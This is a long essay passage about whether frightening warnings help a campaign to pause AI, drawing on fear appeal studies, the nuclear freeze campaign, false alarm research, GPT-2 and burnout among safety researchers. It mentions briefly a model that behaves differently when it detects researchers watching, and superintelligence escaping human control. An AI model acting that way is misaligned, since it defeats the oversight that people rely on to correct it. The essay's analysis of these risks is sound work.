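Health research gives reason to expect that frightening messages will change attitudes and intentions more than behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies it covers measured behavior. In that study, people saw a flipchart about tetanus vaccination either with or without a fear appeal, and the researchers detected no difference between the groups in the share who then got the vaccine.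 Vaccination is a one-time act with an obvious benefit to the person who takes it, so fear should prompt it more easily than it prompts political campaigning.

The experiments also get people to read or listen more closely than they otherwise would. Hou and colleagues paid each reader $16.50 and excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. The Harvard audience had set aside an evening. Outside a study, most people would scroll past the same articles, and those who read them would soon see others in which someone calls the danger hype. In Witte's model, a message has no effect on people who ignore it at the first step, however well it works on those who finish it.

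Small effects could still matter. If a warning moved 1% of voters from indifference to real concern, politicians in close elections might notice, but an experiment with a hundred readers would almost certainly be too small to detect the change. Warnings may also work through a few influential people rather than the average reader. For example, the extinction statement reached Ursula von der Leyen, which no survey of the public would have shown.

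These studies don't include the people who would have to carry out a pause. Hou and colleagues even excluded people with degrees in computer science. The chief executive of an AI company who reads a frightening article has much more self-efficacy than an ordinary reader, because he could order his company to stop. But he may doubt response efficacy if he expects his rivals to continue.

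## The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s

In the early 1980s, Americans who feared nuclear war built a mass movement to demand that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their nuclear arsenals together. The movement is the closest historical precedent for a campaign to pause AI because it combined widespread public fear with a demand that rivals stop at the same time. The two governments never adopted the freeze, but they signed arms control treaties a few years later. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to those treaties.

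### Why both sides had to stop

In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Wittner traces the campaign to Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher who addressed a meeting of peace activists in December 1979. Several of their organizations wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons unilaterally. Forsberg told them that if they called on both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop, "the great majority of the American people" would agree. She thought the peace groups needed a common goal they could reach. A mutual freeze would also leave the military balance as it was, so neither country would have to fear falling behind. The demand suited an assurance game, since each country would have to stop only if the other did.

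The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* describes a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons and to stop testing and assembling warheads. They would also stop testing, building and deploying the missiles that carried the warheads, and would add no nuclear bombers. They could still repair their existing weapons or replace them with the same model. The ban on testing would keep both sides from making their weapons much better. Because production would also stop, neither could build up a stockpile to deploy quickly if the agreement collapsed.

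Voters could understand the basic request without knowing any of this. An opinion article in the Daily Hampshire Gazette, a Massachusetts newspaper, attributes the movement's success to "one clear demand". But the simple wording postponed some hard questions, such as what to do about aircraft that could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs. Some critics who liked the idea of a freeze expected negotiators to spend years on such details while the arms race continued.

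A freeze also favors whoever is ahead when it starts. The United States had proposed a partial freeze in 1964, and the Soviet Union refused because it would have stayed behind. In 1982 President Reagan refused because he believed the Soviet Union now had a "definite margin of superiority". Freeze supporters thought the two sides were about equal, since the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles but the United States had more warheads. When arsenals differ this much, each government can sincerely believe it is the weaker one. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev publicly called for a freeze in May 1982, but this did not persuade Reagan, who distrusted the offer and disliked the terms.

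### From town meetings to Congress

Many Americans already feared nuclear war before the freeze campaign became well known, and the campaign gave them something to ask for. In one poll from late 1981, three quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Officials in Reagan's administration had tried to calm the fear but made it worse. One of them, Thomas K. Jones, said that people could survive in ditches covered with doors and dirt, and that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it". In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar attributes the movement's rapid growth mainly to such remarks and to Reagan's arms buildup.

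| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1980 | 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts vote for a freeze |
| 10 March 1982 | Members of both parties introduce a freeze resolution in Congress |
| 12 June 1982 | Between 750,000 and a million people rally in New York |
| 5 August 1982 | The House of Representatives rejects a freeze resolution, 204 to 202 |
| September and November 1982 | The freeze wins in nine of the ten states that vote on it |
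| 4 May 1983 | The House passes an amended freeze resolution, 278 to 149 |
| 31 October 1983 | The Senate votes 58 to 40 to set a freeze amendment aside |
| 20 November 1983 | The television network ABC broadcasts "The Day After" |
| November 1984 | Reagan wins re-election |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |

Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* gives the lower estimate for the New York rally, and Wittner gives the higher one. By either estimate, it was the largest protest in American history up to that time. The 1982 referendums covered about a third of the country's voters. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% favored a freeze and 20% opposed it.

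YouGov's 2023 poll found almost as much support for a six-month AI pause. The freeze campaign turned its support into rallies and votes, but the issue was of limited importance to voters when they chose their leaders. In California, 52% voted for the freeze, and on the same day the state elected a senator, Pete Wilson, who had opposed it. Two years later Reagan easily beat Walter Mondale, whose party had put the freeze in its platform.

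Politicians could also support the freeze without committing to much. The resolution the House passed was not binding, and opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. A week later, Maar notes, Congress authorized money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. In December 1983 the campaign decided to ask Congress for a stronger measure, which would halt funding for certain weapons tests and deployments as long as the Soviet Union also halted them. The campaign then lost some of its earlier support in Congress, because members could no longer back the freeze and vote for the MX as well.

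The White House took the campaign seriously. In memos that Maar found in Reagan's presidential library, one official advised against mocking freeze supporters, because their beliefs might have strong moral roots. Another suggested adopting the word "freeze" to win some of them over. But Reagan claimed in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed the campaign.

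Reagan's most effective answer to the freeze campaign was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a missile shield that he announced in March 1983. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to him the previous summer as "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze supporters. Maar thinks the movement never recovered from it. SDI let Reagan agree with frightened people about the danger while offering a remedy that did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union. Nobody knew whether the shield would work, but it gave people a reason to think they did not need a freeze.

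### "The Day After" and its audience

About 100 million people watched "The Day After", a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". Freeze groups, hoping to recruit some of the viewers, obtained early copies, organized viewing parties and prepared discussion guides. Conservatives predicted public hysteria, and doctors cleared their schedules to help distressed viewers.

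Overpeck found that the reaction disappointed both sides. Some viewers were badly upset, but the telephone hotlines were mostly quiet. A George Washington University poll found the same support for the freeze before and after the broadcast. Another found that afterward more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies and more thought nuclear war unlikely. Support for a freeze was already above 70%, so the film had few people left to convert. Viewers also tended to interpret the film through the opinions they already held. One family that favored the freeze called the film a slap in the face to the complacent, while a family that opposed the freeze called it propaganda.

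Polls about policy did not measure the film's other effects. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. In the second survey, people had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a nuclear war. They felt more passive about the prospect of one, thought they were less likely to survive it, and had less desire to survive. But nuclear war was also more salient to them, and they were more likely to say they intended to act to prevent it, especially if they had watched the film.

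Steyaert (1985) expected the film to weaken people's intention to act, because it would frighten them without offering a clear remedy. In the household survey, people did feel less able to help, but they still said they would try. This fits poorly with Witte's model, which would predict avoidance or denial. But people may have overstated what they would do, since the survey recorded only intentions.

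Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak took this as a sign that the weeks of controversy had affected everyone. It also means that the study had no clean comparison group, so other news could explain some of the changes. For example, the Soviet Union walked out of talks on missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast.

Reagan watched the film at Camp David more than a month before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". In *The Day After*, Craig (2023) believes that the film helped to change Reagan's course and made the world safer. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, since he went ahead with new missiles in Europe. The film did make him more anxious to prevent a nuclear war, but he concluded that he should speed up SDI. Maar quotes another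 diary entry, in which Reagan wanted his secretary of state to go on television after the film and say that it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

### What brought about the treaties

The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which cut long-range weapons, followed in 1991. Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. A University of Notre Dame (2025) article also says the freeze and disarmament campaigns helped end the arms race. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf made a related argument in a 1998 book on how protest affected American arms control policy.

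Their best evidence is what officials said and feared. David Gergen, the White House communications director, told Knopf that many in the administration saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of its defense program. In April 1982, about five weeks after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the fall of 1983, he told George Shultz, his secretary of state, that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

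Protest also influenced the terms of one proposal. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles, a proposal known as the zero option. An article on History News Network quotes an explanation that it was meant to deal with "street-level criticism". On the evening of the offer, a State Department official, Richard Burt, told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from protesters' banners, which rejected both sides' missiles by name. Many observers thought Reagan had made the offer because he expected the Soviet Union to refuse. But it later became the basis of the INF Treaty, so the protesters may have helped shape the treaty's terms. These protesters were mostly European, however, and the American freeze campaign did not become a national force until 1982.

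Historians who doubt the movement's influence have several other explanations. One is that Reagan himself wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, a view that Maar, who defends the movement, attributes to Paul Lettow, Martin Anderson and Annelise Anderson. Reagan's remark to Shultz fits this view as well as it fits Wittner's. A president who only wanted to quiet the protesters could have accepted a freeze, a much smaller step than abolition. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze Movement* notes that Reagan's proposals went beyond the movement's aims. Maar replies that Reagan had earlier seen no point in renouncing the first use of nuclear weapons, and that he left much of his nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control.

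Others credit military pressure. NATO began deploying its new missiles in Europe in November 1983, and the INF Treaty later eliminated both these and the Soviet medium-range missiles. A freeze in 1982 would have let the Soviet Union keep its missiles and left NATO with none of its own to trade away. But the deployment also led the Soviet Union to leave the talks for more than a year, and Soviet leaders before Gorbachev made no concessions in response.

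The timing suggests that Gorbachev mattered most. Reagan's convictions, his arms buildup and the mass protests were in place by the end of 1983, but there was no agreement until after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Wittner accepts that Gorbachev was essential but argues that the peace movement had influenced him too. Gorbachev said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations, and he met their leaders often. But he had reason to flatter Western activists, so his statement is weaker evidence than his temporary halt to Soviet nuclear tests, which Wittner says they had advised. Scientists were another channel of influence. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) date their part in the international discussions to the early 1980s, when the freeze movement was growing.

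There is good evidence that the movement changed how Reagan talked, fair evidence that protest affected what he offered, and weak evidence that the American campaign caused the treaties. The sociologist David Meyer says antinuclear activists have occasionally achieved "modest wins" that took "extraordinary effort", which seems about right for the freeze. The campaign probably made it harder for Reagan to refuse to negotiate, but it could not produce the willing Soviet leadership that a treaty also required.

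### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some writers on AI have used the freeze campaign to estimate what protest can do. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the influence of protest at 20–40% for Reagan's move toward a freeze and 5–15% for the treaties that followed. These are one writer's judgments, and Reagan never accepted a freeze in Forsberg's sense, but the evidence does suggest that protest influenced his position more than it influenced the treaties. The writer is pessimistic about AI protests because few in the political elite support a pause, and expects the protests to affect public awareness more than policy. The freeze, by contrast, had the support of the Catholic bishops, 25 national labor unions and at least one legislative chamber in 23 states. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports an expert's view that slowing AI could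 be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties.

The number of actors supports that view. In the 1980s, two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, and each could order its own laboratories to stop. Several competing companies in at least two countries build the most advanced AI today. The United States and China could in principle reduce the number of actors to two by regulating their companies, but would first have to overcome the companies' resistance.

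Verification is harder to compare. Satellites could count missile silos, and seismometers could detect most underground explosions, but verifying a freeze on making warheads would have required intrusive inspections that both countries might have refused. A pause on AI would have a similar gap, because research into better algorithms is hard to detect. AI also poses a greater dual-use problem, because almost every advanced AI chip has harmless uses as well as dangerous ones, whereas aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs were an awkward exception in the freeze proposal.

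The economic incentives are also less favorable to an AI pause than they were to a nuclear freeze. Governments paid for nuclear weapons and earned nothing from them, so a freeze would have saved public money. The marchers in New York made this argument in their slogan, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". Weapons manufacturers would have lost contracts, but ordinary people would not have missed the new missiles. AI companies sell to the public, so a pause would cost the companies revenue and deny customers improvements that many of them want.

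Finally, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nobody in the freeze debate had to prove that the danger was real. Reagan could say of "The Day After" that "it didn't say anything we didn't already know", and then argue about how to prevent a war. AI has caused harm, but not a catastrophe on the scale campaigners fear, so they have to persuade people of the danger before they can argue about the remedy. Even if they succeed, a government might respond as Reagan did with SDI, by promising a technical defense instead of a halt.

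The freeze campaign's partial success also came slowly. Forsberg and her allies published their proposal in April 1980, and the INF Treaty came more than seven and a half years later. In the meantime, the United States built several of the weapons the campaign had wanted to prevent. A late agreement was still worth having because governments could dismantle missiles they had already deployed. People who expect superintelligence to escape human control do not think it could be dismantled afterward, so in their view an agreement that late might be useless.

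## False alarms and lost credibility

The nuclear war that many Americans feared in the early 1980s never came, and the disasters that people warn about with AI may not come either. If the public is convinced that disaster is near and nothing happens, people may ignore the next warning, even if the evidence for it is better. Emergency planners have worried about this "cry wolf" effect for decades. According to *Crying Wolf*, an article from the Australian fire research center Bushfire CRC, the effect has become conventional wisdom.

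### How likely a disaster must be to justify a warning

Someone watching for a danger can err by raising a false alarm or by staying silent when the danger is real. A person who warns more readily will raise more false alarms but miss fewer disasters, so the right threshold for warning depends on how much harm each mistake does.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $100 million. It is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%, because the expected loss is then more than $1 million. A town that takes it 100 times, each time at a 2% risk, spends $100 million and avoids about $200 million in losses, even though about 98 of the 100 alarms are false. So a long run of false alarms doesn't show that anyone was wrong to raise them.

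In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy twice tells his village that there is a 5% chance of a wolf, and no wolf appears. The villagers decide he is an alarmist and ignore his third warning, and the wolf eats them. The first two warnings gave them almost no reason to distrust him, because even if his estimates were perfect, no wolf would appear either time in about 90% of cases. If he had claimed a 90% chance each time, that would happen in only 1% of cases, and the villagers would have had good reason to stop believing him. Exaggeration can therefore destroy a speaker's credibility even among listeners who reason well.

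Real listeners also lose patience with warnings that were reasonable. Suppose future warnings would save the town 200 in total, and each false alarm makes 5% of the residents stop listening. Each false alarm then costs another 10 in lost attention. Call this cost k. Since a warning is false with probability 1 − p, it is worthwhile when

100p ≥ 1 + k(1 − p), or p ≥ (1 + k)/(100 + k)

| Lost attention per false alarm (k) | Risk needed to justify a warning | Share of warnings at that risk that are false |
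|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 1 | 2% | 98% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 50 | 34% | 66% |

Losing people's attention does more harm when the possible loss is human extinction, because later warnings would be about extinction too. Suppose the loss is 1,000,000 instead of 100, and later warnings would be expected to prevent half of it. Losing 5% of people's attention then adds 25,000 to the expected loss, and the threshold is about 2.4%, compared with 0.0001% if false alarms didn't reduce attention. The threshold would be lower if the disaster might come before anyone could give a second warning.

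Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out a fuller model for weather forecasters. They assumed that fewer people obey warnings issued at lower risks. In the case where this mattered most, the precaution again cost a hundredth of the loss. By their formula, about 40% of people would obey if forecasters warned at a 1% risk, and about 79% if they warned only above 30%. The higher threshold cut the total expected cost by about half.

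Roulston and Smith found that raising the threshold for issuing warnings achieved little when forecasters were rarely confident that a disaster was coming and the public was very intolerant of false alarms. AI may be such a case. If nobody can be confident of a catastrophe until it has begun, a campaigner who waits for stronger evidence may never give a warning.

Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters state the probability and let listeners decide what to do. This also fits the duty of candor, because a speaker who believes the risk is 5% can say so without claiming that disaster is coming. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people understood the risk better and trusted the warning more when it gave probabilities than when it only outlined the area in danger on a map.

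### What tornado warnings show

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so they are a good test of how many false alarms people will tolerate. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. They found that, other things being equal, a false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more tornado deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

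This is the strongest evidence for the cry-wolf objection, but Simmons and Sutter did not conclude that forecasters should warn less. False alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount, so the two researchers inferred that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. The best available policy still produced many false alarms.

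Casualty figures can't show why people died, so later researchers asked residents what they did. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people soon after 17 severe weather events. Although the true false alarm rate in most areas was above 50%, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. In the main analysis, a county's true rate did not predict what its residents thought the rate was, but it did predict whether they took protective action. By the study's estimate, a county rate ten percentage points higher reduced the odds that someone took such action by about 18%.

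It is strange that the false alarm rate should affect people's behavior when they misjudge it. Perhaps people learn from false alarms without keeping count, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way that Trainor and colleagues did not measure. The researchers urge caution, and only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and did not find the same effect. Respondents estimated their local false-alarm rate at 39% on average, but the true average for their counties was about 87%. The true rate did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, which is the opposite of what the cry-wolf objection predicts. When asked how a false alarm would affect them,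 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% also said they would be more critical. These answers are people's guesses about their own behavior and may be too flattering.

Trust may matter more than the number of mistakes. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust in the agency were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. The study counted missed tornadoes as errors along with false alarms, so an agency that stays silent to protect its reputation can also damage it by missing a tornado.

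The studies suggest that false alarms weaken later warnings somewhat, but much less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The damage is probably greater when people can trace repeated false alarms to one source. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports on Carnation, a town in Washington State where an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said next time she would wait to find out whether the danger was real. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public, because this reduces skepticism and builds trust.

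People who warn about AI probably have less room for error than tornado forecasters. Alabama residents know tornadoes are real because tornadoes hit the state every year, so they take a false alarm to mean only that one storm missed. When a predicted AI disaster doesn't happen, some people will conclude that no such disaster is possible.

### The 1976 swine flu program

For most people, a tornado warning means half an hour in a basement, but in 1976 the US government responded to a flu alarm by vaccinating tens of millions of people. Early that year, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught an unusual flu, and one of them died. Sencer and Millar were running the government's response at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), they recall that the virus resembled the one scientists then believed had caused the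 1918 pandemic, and that blood tests suggested it had infected more than 200 soldiers.

In 1976, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote in a memo that swine flu was projected to kill one million Americans that year. President Gerald Ford was more careful in public. He said that nobody knew exactly how serious the threat was, but that the country should not take a chance, and he proposed vaccinating everyone.

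Vaccination began in October and reached 45 million people in ten weeks, according to Sencer in *Swine-Origin Influenza*. The pandemic never came, but some of those people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The government suspended the program in December. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* reports about 450 cases and an added risk of about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. More than 30 of the patients died, according to History News Network.

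The decision was easier to defend than its outcome suggests. At the rate of 30 deaths among 45 million people, vaccinating all 218 million Americans would have meant about 145 deaths. If the vaccine would have prevented half of the million deaths in Mathews's memo, then, counting deaths alone, vaccinating everyone was worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 0.03%. Officials did not know about the side effect in advance. The calculation also leaves out paralysis and money, but even a threshold a hundred times higher would be only 3%.

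A better criticism is that the government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus appeared somewhere else, as some experts proposed at the time. Defenders of the program answered that flu might spread faster than officials could vaccinate people. The dispute is much like the one over whether to pause AI now or wait until tests reveal a dangerous ability.

The alarm also interfered with protection against other diseases. In the introduction to *The Swine Flu Affair*, the next health secretary recalls having to decide, less than two weeks after taking office, whether to release flu vaccine that the government had withheld because of the side effect. The program was also meant to protect high-risk people against A/Victoria, a different flu strain.

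The evidence that the 1976 swine flu vaccination program had a lasting effect on trust is weaker than the program's reputation suggests. Discover Magazine's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes a claim that it caused "an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". During the 1990s, however, flu vaccination among Americans over 65 rose from about a third to about two thirds. When another swine flu did cause a pandemic in 2009, about 80 million Americans took the vaccine, a slightly larger share of the population than in 1976. These figures can't show how many people would have been vaccinated without the earlier failure.

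Some of the distrust began before anyone knew about the side effect. Klein writes for History.com that Congress agreed to cover the manufacturers' liability for injuries, which Sencer and Millar believed had undermined public confidence in the vaccine. So the way the government carried out the precaution may have damaged trust as much as the failed forecast did.

### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so experts feared that on 1 January 2000 computers in banks, power stations and hospitals would treat the date as 1900. By a common estimate, governments and companies spent at least $300 billion worldwide fixing or replacing their systems. Very little went wrong, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax.

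But successful Y2K repairs would also have produced a quiet New Year. The skeptics' one good piece of evidence is that countries that prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that these countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. Without a comparable country where nobody repaired anything, it is hard to say how much of the spending was necessary.

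### GPT-2

The best-known false alarm about AI came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. Many headlines reduced this to the claim that the model was too dangerous to release. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, jokingly asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human might also spread fake news.

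OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two Brown University computer scientists had already built and published their own copy. Critics have cited the episode ever since as an example of AI companies and safety advocates calling harmless systems dangerous, out of timidity or for publicity.

OpenAI later moved toward the critics' view. In a 2025 document about its approach to safety, it described itself as having been very cautious with GPT-2 relative to how powerful the system seemed. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and since left the company, objected that the caution was reasonable given what people knew in 2019, and that GPT-2's harmlessness did not prove otherwise.

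The threshold calculation supports Brundage. The delay kept other researchers from using one model for about nine months, so even a small chance of serious misuse could justify it. The fear was early but had some basis, since spammers and propagandists did adopt more capable language models a few years later. But few people remember that OpenAI had doubts about its own decision. A speaker who gives a careful warning may still lose credibility because of how headlines report it.

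### A pause with no disaster

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, favored a worldwide pause but feared that governments would ban only large training runs. He thought such a ban might end for several reasons, including a sense that its advocates had "cried wolf". Its end might then cause a sudden jump in progress, which opponents of a pause also predict, and a more intense international race.

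People who give a warning risk less credibility if it is ignored than if it is acted on. The 2023 pause letter did not predict a disaster within six months, so the absence of one did not refute it. A real pause would be more like the swine flu program. Companies would lose money, patients might wait longer for new drugs, and the public would see these harms but no catastrophe.

The public could also dismiss a successful pause as unnecessary, as happened with the Year 2000 repairs, because no disaster would occur in either case. Advocates could guard against this by saying beforehand what the pause should achieve besides avoiding catastrophe. One goal might be a test that reliably shows when a model behaves differently because it detects that researchers are watching. Advocates could point to the test if researchers developed it during the pause, and even if they didn't, the public would at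 least be judging the pause by what it was meant to achieve.

### Failed reassurances

Some critics fault AI campaigners for false alarms that other people raised about other dangers. In an article on the pause letter, the libertarian magazine Reason (2023) cited Paul Ehrlich's prediction that hundreds of millions of people would die of famine in the 1970s, and a forecast that 75% of animal species would be extinct before 2000. It is sensible to be skeptical at first of any new prediction of doom, but a list of failed warnings can't show how often such warnings fail, because it leaves out those that came true, such as the warnings of a pandemic before COVID-19.

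The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a stronger version of the argument. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, quotes him as writing that false alarms about catastrophic risks "can themselves be catastrophic". Pinker's examples included the nuclear arms race and the Iraq war. In the threshold calculation, the harm from a precaution may therefore be far greater than 1. Going to war over suspected weapons requires much stronger evidence than going to the basement. How far this counts against a pause depends on how much people would lose by getting advanced AI later.

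In 2023 Pinker called discussions of AI as an existential threat "unmoored" from real AI, psychology and the history of technology (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). Three years later, he declined Scott Alexander's challenge to a public debate and answered in an open letter. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, he still considered the risk of extinction exaggerated, but admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. He also said that many of the people driving the race had come from the group that warned about it.

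Alexander replied that Pinker's reassurances also had a poor record. By his account, Pinker had doubted further progress since 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 both men joined a wider argument over whether larger models would overcome failures such as GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that they would, Pinker guessed otherwise, and GPT-4 managed the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would "improve exponentially". Alexander's version of the 2022 argument matches one written at the time. Aaronson (2022), who was on Alexander's side, recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker had been more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

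Someone who trusts safety advocates less because of GPT-2 should, by the same standard, trust Pinker less because of GPT-3. In the threshold calculation, wrongly dismissing a danger is also the worse mistake. But Pinker's failed forecasts were about AI's capabilities, which have grown greatly without causing a catastrophe. His main argument against the risk of extinction is that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Better models alone do not refute that argument, although an AI system could do great harm while pursuing another goal.

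Pinker's alternative is careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. Alexander, who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 20%, also wants international agreements to slow AI down. Pinker's approach also has the cry-wolf problem. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that operate without adequate limits, and if his precautions against them work, people may later say they were unnecessary.

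## What lasting alarm does to the people who feel it

Besides eroding trust when they prove false, warnings can harm the people who believe them. Someone who accepts that AI may kill her family has to live with that belief, perhaps for decades. Researchers who work on AI risk have lived with it longest. They would also have to do the safety work during a pause, which would achieve less if fear had worn them out. They have argued for years about how frightened they should be, but most of the evidence that could settle the argument comes from studies of other people.

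### How long the emergency lasts

The best-known case against treating AI risk as a permanent crisis is Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and had watched many people put parts of their lives on hold because of AI.

Her first principle is that the sacrifices worth making depend on how long the emergency will last. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, meals and exercise, running up debts or calling in favors, but they suffer for it later. Someone with five hours to deal with a problem may be right to stay up all night, but someone with a year will probably do better by sleeping as usual. Acute alarm suits short emergencies, but people who are chronically alarmed are tempted to keep making the same sacrifices for years.

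Her second principle is that how much people should give up depends on how well they know what to do. A man who will lose his house unless he pays the mortgage knows exactly what he needs, so he may sensibly take a mind-numbing second job that leaves him no time to read or see friends. When nobody knows how to solve a problem, people can't tell which of their abilities will be useful, so they should be slower to give any of them up.

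Salamon did not know whether the most dangerous period for AI was two years away or more than thirty. But she based her conclusion mainly on the second principle, because she thought nobody had an accurate idea of how to make AI safe. She suspected that many people exhausting themselves on a particular plan would contribute at least as much, even over five years, by building general skills, friendships and knowledge. This part of her argument holds even if the danger is close, but it is weaker for people with a definite task, such as drafting a treaty before a vote.

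She also described a good kind of alarm. Some people who nearly die stop wasting time on habits and obligations they never cared about, and she thought AI risk could be a similar wake-up call. She suggested telling this apart from ordinary overwork by looking at how the person lives. Someone who has woken up exercises, studies and takes an interest in new things, while someone who is wearing himself out lives on stimulants and says he has no time to read a textbook.

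In an earlier essay, Salamon drew on conversations with "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Some stopped believing they were allowed to rest. One of her examples is a person who used to buy hot cocoa without a thought and now wonders each time whether the money should go to preventing extinction. Others went to the beach because it was on their to-do list, and could not enjoy it. None of this amounts to a clinical disorder, and it doesn't show up in a count of hours worked.

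### Two years of overtime and six months away

Suppose a researcher normally produces one unit of work a month. A new AI model frightens her, and she works 10% more hours for two years. Then she burns out and takes six months off work.

| Months elapsed | Total work at a steady pace | Total work with overtime, then burnout |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 13.2 |
| 24 | 24 | 26.4 |
| 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
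| 30 | 30 | 26.4 |

She gains 2.4 months of work from the overtime and loses six to the absence, so over thirty months she produces 12% less than she would have at her usual hours. Any absence longer than 2.4 months would have made the overtime a net loss.

But she is ahead until the middle of the twenty-seventh month, so if the emergency had ended after exactly two years, the overtime would have been the right choice, as Salamon's first principle implies. Nobody knows when useful safety work will stop being possible. If the chance of that is the same every month, the overtime is the better choice only if there is at least a 49% chance each year that time runs out. Someone who puts the chance at 10% a year, already a frightening forecast, should keep normal hours.

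The example assumes that burnout is certain. If it isn't, the overtime is worthwhile on average when the chance of burning out is below 40% (2.4 ÷ 6). If tiredness makes her extra hours half as productive as ordinary ones, the limit falls to 20%. Most researchers don't know their own chance of burning out, so they can't use these figures.

Six months may also be too short. One person who left a career working with children for a job in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, described being unproductive and unhappy there for years. They then tried to return to their old career and could no longer do it as well.

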